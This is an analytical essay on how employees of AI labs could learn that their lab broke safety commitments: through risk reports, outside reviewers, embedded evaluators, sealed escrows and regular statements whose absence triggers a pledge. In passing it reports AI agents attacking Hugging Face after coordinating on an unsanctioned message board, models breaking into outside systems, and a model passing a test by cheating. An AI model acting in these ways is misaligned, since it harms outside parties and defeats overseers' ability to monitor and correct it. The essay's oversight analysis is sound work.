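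To learn a model's test results, OpenAI employees have to request a summary, which also covers what the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, recommended. OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. Company leaders make the final decision, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to give employees an account of it. So an employee could learn that the panel wanted more safeguards without learning whether the leaders agreed.

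Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the rules was coming. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The separate framework that OpenAI wrote to meet California and EU law does not promise reports to employees.

Anthropic has made it easier to report a suspected breach. Employees can now report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a procedure for informal inquiries about possible violations. This procedure would suit an engineer who knows that a training run is continuing but not whether the model has passed a threshold.

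Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on internal reports of possible breaches, whether or not the company substantiates them. Other employees are not guaranteed these updates. In 2025 Anthropic said it would periodically release information about such reports to the public. Now it says only that it may give public notice of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

A promise to share a report doesn't show how many employees read it. But Anthropic relies on some of them reading it, because it expects those who see the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much.

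### What the signers would learn, and when

Suppose the invented lab adopts Anthropic's July rules. If it picks the 200 readers of the full report at random from its 3,000 staff, about 27 of them will be signers, compared with an average of 1.6 among the twelve evaluators. The other 373 or so signers will get the redacted version. Because the lab sends out the report, no signer has to break a confidentiality agreement, and each can assume that the others have received a version too. A staff report can therefore give signers much of the shared knowledge that a public announcement would, as long as they open it.

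A report may appear long after a red line is crossed. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each describes the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a lab on that schedule crossed a line the day after one report's cut-off date, the next report might not appear for about seven months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. That is much quicker, but the 30 days begin only when the company reaches that conclusion.

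A bigger gap for the invented lab's first clause is that Risk Reports cover only models the company has released or uses internally, which leaves out a model that is still in training and not yet in use. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from safeguards it described in an earlier report. If an earlier report had mentioned the missing safeguard, signers might read about its absence after the training run had finished. Otherwise, they might read nothing until the lab put the model to use. The 2025 summaries contained less, but Anthropic tied them to assessments of particular models, so they could have reached staff closer to a decision.

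The reports would help even less with the third clause, on military use. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks, and a lab can break its own rules for military customers without creating such a risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, but the company doesn't promise to share those reviews with staff.

Unlike Anthropic's scheduled reports, OpenAI's right to ask lets an evaluator tip off colleagues without sending them the test record. Telling them to ask for the summary of the March tests reveals far less than the record would, and each of them is entitled to ask. The company might still treat her message as a hint about confidential results. Signers could protect her by requesting the summary after every round of tests, so that no request depends on a tip.

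However, both companies write the reports that the signers read. Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The officer also interprets the policy when its wording is unclear. If an officer with the same role at the invented lab concluded that a safeguard wasn't required, the report could describe training without it as fully compliant. Signers would notice only if the report clearly listed the safeguards in place and they compared that list with their own copy of the framework.

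### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

An outside reviewer can challenge the lab's account. Under its rules, Anthropic can redact the reviewer's copy of the Risk Report only where the law requires it or to protect the company's legal rights, not just because material is sensitive. Anthropic sends the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, so a review could appear about five weeks after the board sees the report.

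The reviewer may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic places no other limits on what the reviewer publishes, including criticism of the company's conduct. The reviewer must also assess the redactions in the public version and say whether any of them bear on its disagreements with the report, so readers can learn that a redaction matters without seeing the redacted text.

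In February, Anthropic only had to consult the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about its choice of reviewer. Since April, the trust has had to approve the choice, and it can also request a review itself. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its staff must have no close personal ties to anyone there. These rules offer better protection than letting a lab hire whomever it likes, but they depend on how willing the trust is to refuse a candidate.

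These rules require Anthropic to complete a review on its own initiative only when the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much from its public version that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. One way to cross that threshold is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A lab could do many things that worry signers long before then. Anthropic has done more than the rules require, since METR has reviewed several Risk Reports over the past year.

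Since July, Anthropic has also been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part. This lets a biologist review the biology and a security expert review the security. But if one chapter shows that a model passed a threshold and another shows that a safeguard was missing, each reviewer might see only one of the two facts needed to tell that a red line was crossed.

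Reviewers also can't easily find what a document's writers left out or never knew. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, so even a careful outside reviewer could not have learned of it from a Risk Report that spring.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An outsider can establish more from a lab's raw records. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, documented the Hugging Face attack, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 26 August METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

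Outsiders could not have counted those messages without OpenAI's help. The report came out 37 days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, far sooner than a half-yearly report might have. Employees elsewhere in the company could then compare OpenAI's account with an outsider's.

METR called its work a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Whether a pledge was broken would more often depend on what managers knew and decided. METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents could uncover some of that, because it includes interviewing employees and studying training conditions as well as reading transcripts. By early October METR was also investigating Anthropic's break-ins.

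But METR could begin investigating only after the attack became known. An investigation like this helps signers judge an incident they have already heard about, but is much less likely to reveal others.

### Evaluators inside the labs

To find a problem that nobody has reported, evaluators need to be present during the work. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, September 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and an outsider can't learn those from the model alone. Apollo evaluates AI models and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the idea. The argument still fits the invented lab's first clause well, since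 a missing safeguard during training might leave no trace in the finished model.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

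OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo's agreement provides for six people, four months and two reports, and allows redactions. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on outside auditors that it signed later that month.

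| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who chooses the outsider | What comes out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an Anthropic Risk Report | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | A public review, ideally within 30 days of receipt |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Internal evidence of the agents' messages and reasoning | OpenAI, it seems | A public report after 37 days |
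| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, except model architecture | Anthropic | Public risk assessments |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Less than an employee, in Mowshowitz's view | OpenAI | Two reports in four months, with redactions |

An embedded team could also solve part of the legal problem that the invented lab's evaluator faces. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR. If the invented lab gave a similar instruction, the evaluator could show the team her test result without breaking her confidentiality agreement. The team could then check the result against the lab's records. If the team published its finding, all 400 signers would learn of it at the same time.

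She would need to trust the instruction. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI blamed breaches of its information rules and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Either way, an employee who has read about the firings may want written permission before she speaks to an evaluator.

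The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents and to leave some of them unread.

A review team that can read only some of the records is more likely to detect a crossing that left many traces. If the team can read a random fifth of the relevant records, it has a 20 per cent chance of finding a crossing that shows in one record and a 67 per cent chance of finding one that shows in five. A long training run without a safeguard probably leaves many traces, while a setting that an engineer changed for an afternoon may leave only one. An employee who tells the team where to look improves the odds in either case.

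Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. In its October post, Anthropic also listed independence among the things evaluators need. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but signers would have good reason to give more weight to a finding from METR than to one from Accenture. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove that conflict but leave the evaluators dependent on the lab for access.

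### What redactions and limited access can hide

Anthropic lists four reasons for removing material from a Risk Report (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and says there may be others. OpenAI gives intellectual property and safety as examples. Like the general case for secrecy, these reasons justify withholding technical details better than they justify withholding the fact that a lab broke a promise. A lab might reasonably argue that announcing a missing safeguard would invite attackers to exploit the gap. That is a reason to delay the announcement until the lab has closed the gap, and perhaps to tell staff before the public.

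Suppose the invented lab blacks out the paragraph on training safeguards in the version that most staff receive. This is only weak evidence of a crossing, because labs also redact such paragraphs for ordinary reasons. If a signer thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a crossing, and the lab would black out the paragraph 90 per cent of the time after a crossing and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, her estimate should rise to only about 7 per cent.

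An outside reviewer who has read the redacted paragraph can tell her much more. If the reviewer would object to half of the redactions that hid a crossing and 2 per cent of the others, an objection would raise her estimate from 7 to about 66 per cent. That still isn't enough for a signer who has to be 75 per cent sure, but it would be a strong reason to demand an explanation from management.

The reviewer could also state directly that the lab trained a model past its danger threshold without a required safeguard. This statement does not disclose the model's architecture, cost or size, so under terms like Anthropic's, a lab would have trouble arguing that it was confidential. People who draft a pledge could ask their lab to agree in advance that reviewers may publish such statements, whatever else the lab redacts.

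No such term helps if the evaluators never see the evidence. Tom's Guide notes that the labs have considerable control over what outsiders can examine and which risks they investigate. One limit is METR's lack of access to model architecture at Anthropic. An evaluator's report is useful to signers only if it also states what the team asked to see but could not see. Otherwise, signers may take "we found no breach" to mean that there was none.

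Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that would make such reports easier to interpret. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. The invented lab might claim that every model past its danger threshold trains with all the required safeguards. Signers could then promise to act if the evaluators found the claim false. They would all read the same verdict without having to see the test record. The lab could still protect itself by making the claim vaguer or declining to make it.

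## Sealed reports and triggers that fire on silence

Outside evaluators can examine only what a lab lets them see. The twelve staff evaluators at the invented lab already know the test result, and an information escrow would let them report it without the lab's permission. Each could give a sealed report to an outside party, which could open the reports only once enough of them matched.

### Waiting for a matching report

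Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed holding sexual harassment complaints at universities in escrow. A student who would complain if she knew of another victim may stay silent because she might be the only one. Under their proposal, she gives her complaint to an intermediary, which forwards it only when somebody else complains about the same person. She doesn't know whether hers is the first complaint or the second. The escrow also makes the complaints more credible, because neither student could have copied the other unless they colluded.

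Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who each harass up to four students. In their main example, one victim in ten would complain openly without an escrow. Adding an escrow that opened at two reports raised the chance that the university would investigate a harasser from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. The inputs were guesses drawn from informal conversations with professors and students.

An escrow can also make an investigation less likely, because some people who would have complained openly will use it instead, and their reports may never be matched. When 70 per cent of victims would complain openly, adding the escrow reduced the chance of an investigation from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent. In the main example, nearly 75 per cent of sealed reports stayed sealed, and that rose to 97.1 per cent when the escrow required three reports. Ayres and Unkovic therefore favoured a threshold of two. They would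 also let a depositor turn her report into an ordinary complaint at any time.

A threshold of three is less likely to leave reports of a crossed red line sealed than reports of harassment. Many harassers in the simulation had only one or two victims, while twelve people at the invented lab saw the same test result.

### How Callisto keeps a single report unreadable

An escrow operator that could read every deposit could leak one or have to hand it to a court. Callisto, a nonprofit that built a reporting system for sexual assault on college campuses, designed a version that avoids this. People discussing resignation pledges have already pointed to it as a model. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe the design, which works roughly as follows:

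1. The user identifies the accused by an email address, phone number or social media page. A server helps her browser scramble this identifier without learning what it is. The same identifier always gives the same scrambled value.
2. Her browser uses the scrambled value to calculate a straight line on a graph. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the key to her report.
3. The browser stores one point on the line with the encrypted report. Her account determines which point, and only a lawyer working with Callisto can unseal it.
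4. If a second user names the same person, that user's browser calculates the same line but stores a different point. The database notices that the two reports match, and the lawyer uses the two points to draw the line and find the key.

Suppose the line is y = 3x + 7, so the key is 7. One report contains the point (2, 13) and another contains (5, 22). Only one line passes through both points, and it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A lawyer with only (2, 13) could draw a line from that point to any height on the axis, so the point doesn't rule out any key. Callisto does the same with numbers almost 80 digits long.

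A user who reports the same person twice from one account produces the same point both times, so the second report adds no information. For a threshold of three, the system would use a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. Rajan and colleagues set the threshold at two but note that their method extends to any higher number.

For a pledge, reports would be matched on a clause and a model, such as "clause one, the model now in training", instead of on the name of an accused person. The deposit form should offer a menu of these, because reports from two evaluators who described the same event in different words would not match. However, a short menu makes the system easier to attack. Anyone who stole the key that scrambles identifiers could try every entry and see which ones appear in the database, and with three clauses and a few models this would take only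 a handful of guesses. Callisto faces this risk even with a huge number of possible names, so it splits the key between two servers with different administrators.

### Twelve witnesses and a threshold of three

Suppose the lab crosses the line and each of the twelve evaluators independently decides whether to deposit a report. The table gives the chance that the escrow opens and the chance that, if a given evaluator deposits a report, it stays sealed.

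| Reports needed | Opens if each reports with probability 0.1 | Opens if each reports with probability 0.3 | A given report stays sealed (0.1) | A given report stays sealed (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 34% | 91% | 31% | 2% |
| 3 | 11% | 75% | 70% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 51% | 91% | 31% |

With a threshold of three, tripling the reporting rate makes a match nearly seven times as likely. The escrow therefore depends on evaluators expecting one another to use it. If they think hardly anyone will, they have little reason to deposit a report, and as a result few of them will.

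Whether the escrow helps also depends on what the evaluators would do without it. If each had a 5 per cent chance of speaking openly, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one did. If the escrow replaced those open reports and each evaluator had a 10 per cent chance of filing a sealed one, the chance that signers heard anything would fall to 11 per cent, though when they did hear something, it would come from three people instead of one.

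The escrow must accept reports from people who have not signed the pledge. If the lab picks its evaluators at random, the chance that three or more are signers is only about 21 per cent. If only signers could deposit reports, and each did so with probability 0.3, the escrow would open about 1 per cent of the time.

Letting each evaluator choose her own threshold might attract more reports, but it can also keep them sealed. Suppose three evaluators submit reports, with thresholds of two, three and five. The third evaluator's report stays sealed because there are fewer than five reports. That leaves two reports, which is too few for the second evaluator, so hers stays sealed too. The first evaluator's report is then the only one left, and she required two. Ayres and Unkovic rejected personal thresholds partly because depositors might not understand why their reports had stayed sealed.

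Until the escrow opens, the lab may not know that anyone has deposited a report. If the outside party then announces that three people reported the crossing, the lab knows that they are among its twelve evaluators. Each evaluator has a 25 per cent chance of being a reporter, compared with about 8 per cent if there were a single leaker. If 200 people had known the result, each would have a 1.5 per cent chance of being one of the three. The threshold ensures that a reporter is not the only one to come forward, but it does little to hide her in a group of twelve. The lab might hesitate to dismiss all twelve, since it would lose its evaluation team, but it could question them one by one or ask to see their phones.

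Publishing a running total of reports could expose reporters even earlier. Ayres and Unkovic warn that if a small department's total rises by one soon after an incident, a harasser may guess who complained. A pledge's escrow should therefore publish nothing about unmatched reports.

An escrow could also combine the facts behind clause one when three people on different teams each know only one of them. Ayres and Unkovic suggest "suspicion escrows" for people who are unsure whether they have seen wrongdoing. If all three people chose "clause one" from the menu, a lawyer could piece together their accounts after the match. But each would have to suspect a crossing before they had any reason to deposit a report.

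A match may not come until the training run has finished, so the escrow should remind depositors after a week or two that they can still go to a regulator on their own.

### False reports

Three sealed reports are good evidence if the evaluators who wrote them reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a signer thinks a crossing has a 5 per cent chance of having happened, and each evaluator would report a real crossing with probability 0.3 and a nonexistent one with probability 0.02. A match at three reports would raise her estimate to about 96 per cent.

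But all twelve evaluators read the same test record. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the record misleads them all, so that they report at the rate of 0.3 when no crossing occurred, her estimate after a match falls to about 71 per cent, too low for a signer who has to be 75 per cent sure. The escrow prevents evaluators from copying one another, but it can't correct an error in the record they share. Giving the lab a few days to answer before anyone resigns would help correct such an error.

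Deliberate false reports are harder to stop. Colleagues with a grudge could agree to deposit false reports together. A manager could deposit two false reports through borrowed accounts, and a single honest report would then open the escrow and reveal that somebody had talked. Ayres and Unkovic would let the intermediary refuse deposits it thought were in bad faith. They would also stop people withdrawing a report for a year or two, so that nobody could deposit one just to see whether it matched. An intermediary that can't read sealed reports can judge bad faith only after they match. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a protocol that makes false accusations traceable and protects the identity of the accused. An evaluator might hesitate to use it unless she trusted the operator not to treat an honest mistake as a lie.

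The operator also has to confirm that depositors work at the lab. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes tools for this from a Harvard research group. In one, an employee sends a harmless-looking grocery list from her work email account. The message carries a cryptographic signature that proves it came from the company's mail system, and the list contains a code that links it to her report. This shows that she works there, but not that she is one of the twelve evaluators. A company that monitors outgoing mail might also notice that several employees had sent grocery lists to the same address.

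### The legal status of a deposit

Callisto's staff have no key to the sensitive part of a report, so a court order to Callisto would produce only unreadable text. After a match, attorney-client privilege should protect what the lawyers read, because users send their reports to get legal advice. Privilege would be harder to claim for a pledge's escrow if evaluators used it mainly to trigger resignations. The trade-secret immunity for disclosures to lawyers has a similar limit.

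An evaluator could reduce her risk by depositing only a statement that clause one has been met, without the test record, but she would still be disclosing a confidential fact once the escrow opened.

Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, runs an escrow that people at AI labs can already use. Employees of technology companies and US government bodies can deposit a concern in its online safe and ask to hear from a lawyer immediately or only after another report matches theirs. Psst's legal team matches reports by company and area of work, which it can read without decrypting the rest. People who want Psst to contact them confirm on the deposit form that they intend to seek legal advice, which supports a claim of legal privilege. Unlike Callisto's lawyers, Psst's team can decrypt a report before any match, and TIME notes that an opponent could sue to obtain the key.

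GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from a network of investigative journalists, reports that 55 employees deposited concerns with Psst in the first year and that the service had found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. Psst contacts matched depositors separately, and they may never learn who the others are. This protects them, but a pledge also needs someone to tell all 400 signers that the escrow has opened.

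### Asking an expert without revealing the secret

An evaluator may hesitate to deposit a report because she is unsure whether what she saw crossed the red line. Third Opinion, a free service for people working on frontier AI, lets her ask outside experts without naming herself or her employer. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, a post by the nonprofit that created it, she helps choose the experts, who must agree to confidentiality before they see the question. The service deletes the conversation 21 days after the case ends, or earlier if she asks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) now offers the service.

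In the post's example from OpenAI's dispute over exit agreements, an employee could have asked what terms are normal in Silicon Valley and which would be unacceptable or illegal, without showing anyone the contract. Similarly, the invented lab's evaluator could ask whether a model that passes a certain kind of test only by cheating should count as having the dangerous ability.

She has to leave out confidential details, partly because a court could force the service to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, and this limits what the experts can tell her. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a question precise enough to get a useful answer may identify her employer. The service also doesn't pass her concern to other signers. It is most useful before she deposits a report, when an expert's answer might keep her from making a false one or give her enough confidence to make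 a true one.

### A statement that the line has not been crossed

Signers can also ask the lab to publish a regular statement, and they can act if the lab stops publishing it. Suppose the invented lab publishes this sentence on the first of every month, signed by a named executive: "In the past month we did not train any model past the danger threshold without the safeguards that our framework requires." The pledge takes effect if the sentence is missing or altered and the lab doesn't restore it within seven days.

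This has the usual advantages of a public trigger, and it also means that the lab can't avoid resignations by keeping quiet.

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why people should read silence as bad news, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five labs have safety records that deserve scores from 1 to 5, and each lab knows its own score and can prove it. If all five keep quiet, the public assumes an average score of 3. The labs with scores of 4 and 5 do better by publishing, which leaves an average of 2 among the silent ones. The lab with a score of 3 then gains by publishing, and the average falls to 1.5, so the lab with a score of 2 publishes too. Only the worst lab is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

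The argument assumes that publishing has few downsides for a lab and that labs cannot lie. It also assumes that everyone knows each lab has the information and would like a higher score, and that readers are suspicious enough of silence. Any of these assumptions may fail for real labs. For example, a company's lawyers might oppose a monthly promise about safety because someone could sue over it, in which case even a lab with a perfect record would stay silent.

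### When the lab may not know

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop if the silent party might not have the information. A company with bad news can then hide among companies that have no news, because a company usually can't prove that it doesn't know something.

This is a serious problem for break-ins, which labs have found in their own records months after they happened. Suppose the monthly statement says that no model broke into an outside system, and a break-in occurs in 50 of every 1,000 months. The lab publishes the statement if it has checked its records and found no break-in. It stays silent if it has found one or has not checked.

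| Share of months in which the lab checks | Silent months per 1,000 | Silent months with a break-in | Chance of a break-in, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 98% | 69 | 50 | 72% |
| 80% | 240 | 50 | 21% |
| 50% | 525 | 50 | 10% |

If the lab checks in four months out of five, silence is weaker evidence than a single rumour was in the earlier example. Signers who need to be 75 per cent sure could rely on silence only if the lab checked in more than 98 per cent of months.

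The lab could remove much of the ambiguity by instead stating each month that it searched the records of all its test runs and found no break-in. It always knows whether it searched, so it couldn't blame a missing statement on ignorance. A missing statement could still mean either a break-in or a failure to search, so signers should decide beforehand whether both deserve the same response. For many of them, a failure to search might justify demanding an explanation but not resigning.

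### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. They paired people as senders and receivers. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to the receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth.

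If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would have shown every number from 2 to 5, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw nothing. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3. In practice, senders usually showed high numbers and often hid low ones. Receivers who saw nothing guessed too high on average, so senders gained by hiding low numbers. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

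Signers would get little of that practice, since a statement might go missing once in several years and they might never find out why. A written trigger helps because signers decide in advance how to treat silence. If a statement doesn't appear, nobody has to persuade 399 colleagues that its absence means something.

### Warrant canaries

Some internet companies already use statements of this kind, called warrant canaries. A warrant canary is a regular notice that a company has not received a secret government order for its users' data. The law may forbid the company to reveal such an order, so it removes the notice when one arrives and lets users infer why.

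In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit said it had never received a classified request for user information. It left that statement out of its next report, in March 2016. Reddit's chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment either way. Users had good reason to think a request had arrived, but they could not learn what it covered.

A broadly worded canary can mislead users. Riseup, an email provider popular with activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016, and users feared that the authorities had gained wide access to its systems. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants in extortion cases. The canary's wording was so broad that Riseup could not renew it, and Riseup later wrote a narrower one. Each statement in a pledge should likewise cover only one clause. If a single sentence covered all three of the invented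 lab's clauses, signers who saw it disappear would not know whether the lab had skipped a safeguard or signed a military contract.

The comparison fails on an important point, the company's motive. A company that publishes a canary wants to warn its users but a government is stopping it, while a lab that has crossed a red line is hiding its own conduct and would rather keep the statement in place. Canaries rest on the legal theory that a government may forbid speech but can't easily force a company to lie. That theory doesn't help signers when the company is willing to lie.

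### If the lab refuses or lies

A trigger that fires when a lab stops making statements won't work if the lab never agrees to make them. Signers could treat the refusal as a crossing, but the pledge would take effect on its first day, possibly at a lab that had only followed legal advice. They would do better to ask for the statement publicly and treat a refusal as mild evidence of a crossing. The refusal would be stronger evidence if rival labs agreed to similar statements.

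The twelve evaluators could instead make the statements themselves, each privately telling an outside party every month that they had seen no crossing. The outside party would alert the signers if too many evaluators failed to reply. But evaluators may also miss a reply because they are ill or on holiday. If each does so with probability 0.1 in a given month and three missing replies trigger the pledge, the chance of a false trigger is 11 per cent each month, and the chance of at least one in a year is 76 per cent. Requiring six missing replies brings the yearly risk below 1 per cent, but then half the evaluators have to stay silent to trigger the pledge.

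Silence may not protect evaluators legally either, because withholding a reply over a test result communicates that result, and a court might see little difference between that and telling someone. The lab could also forbid the monthly replies. All twelve would then stop at once, which would look like a crossing even if the lab was only enforcing its confidentiality rules, so the pledge would have to treat a ban separately.

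A lab that agrees to the statement might still publish a false one. California's SB 53 makes that riskier by banning materially false statements about compliance. The named executive also has to sign a sentence that twelve employees know is untrue. The lab could avoid an outright lie through careful drafting, for example by promising that it "remains committed to" its safeguards, so the pledge has to fix the exact words and count any unannounced change as an alteration.

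An escrow can catch a false statement even when the statement keeps the agreed wording. If three evaluators deposit reports that contradict it, the outside party can tell the signers that people in a position to know dispute the sentence on the lab's website. With a reporting rate of 0.3, the chance that three evaluators report is 75 per cent. A published falsehood might also raise the rate, because an evaluator who reads it no longer has to wonder whether her managers have failed to notice the problem.
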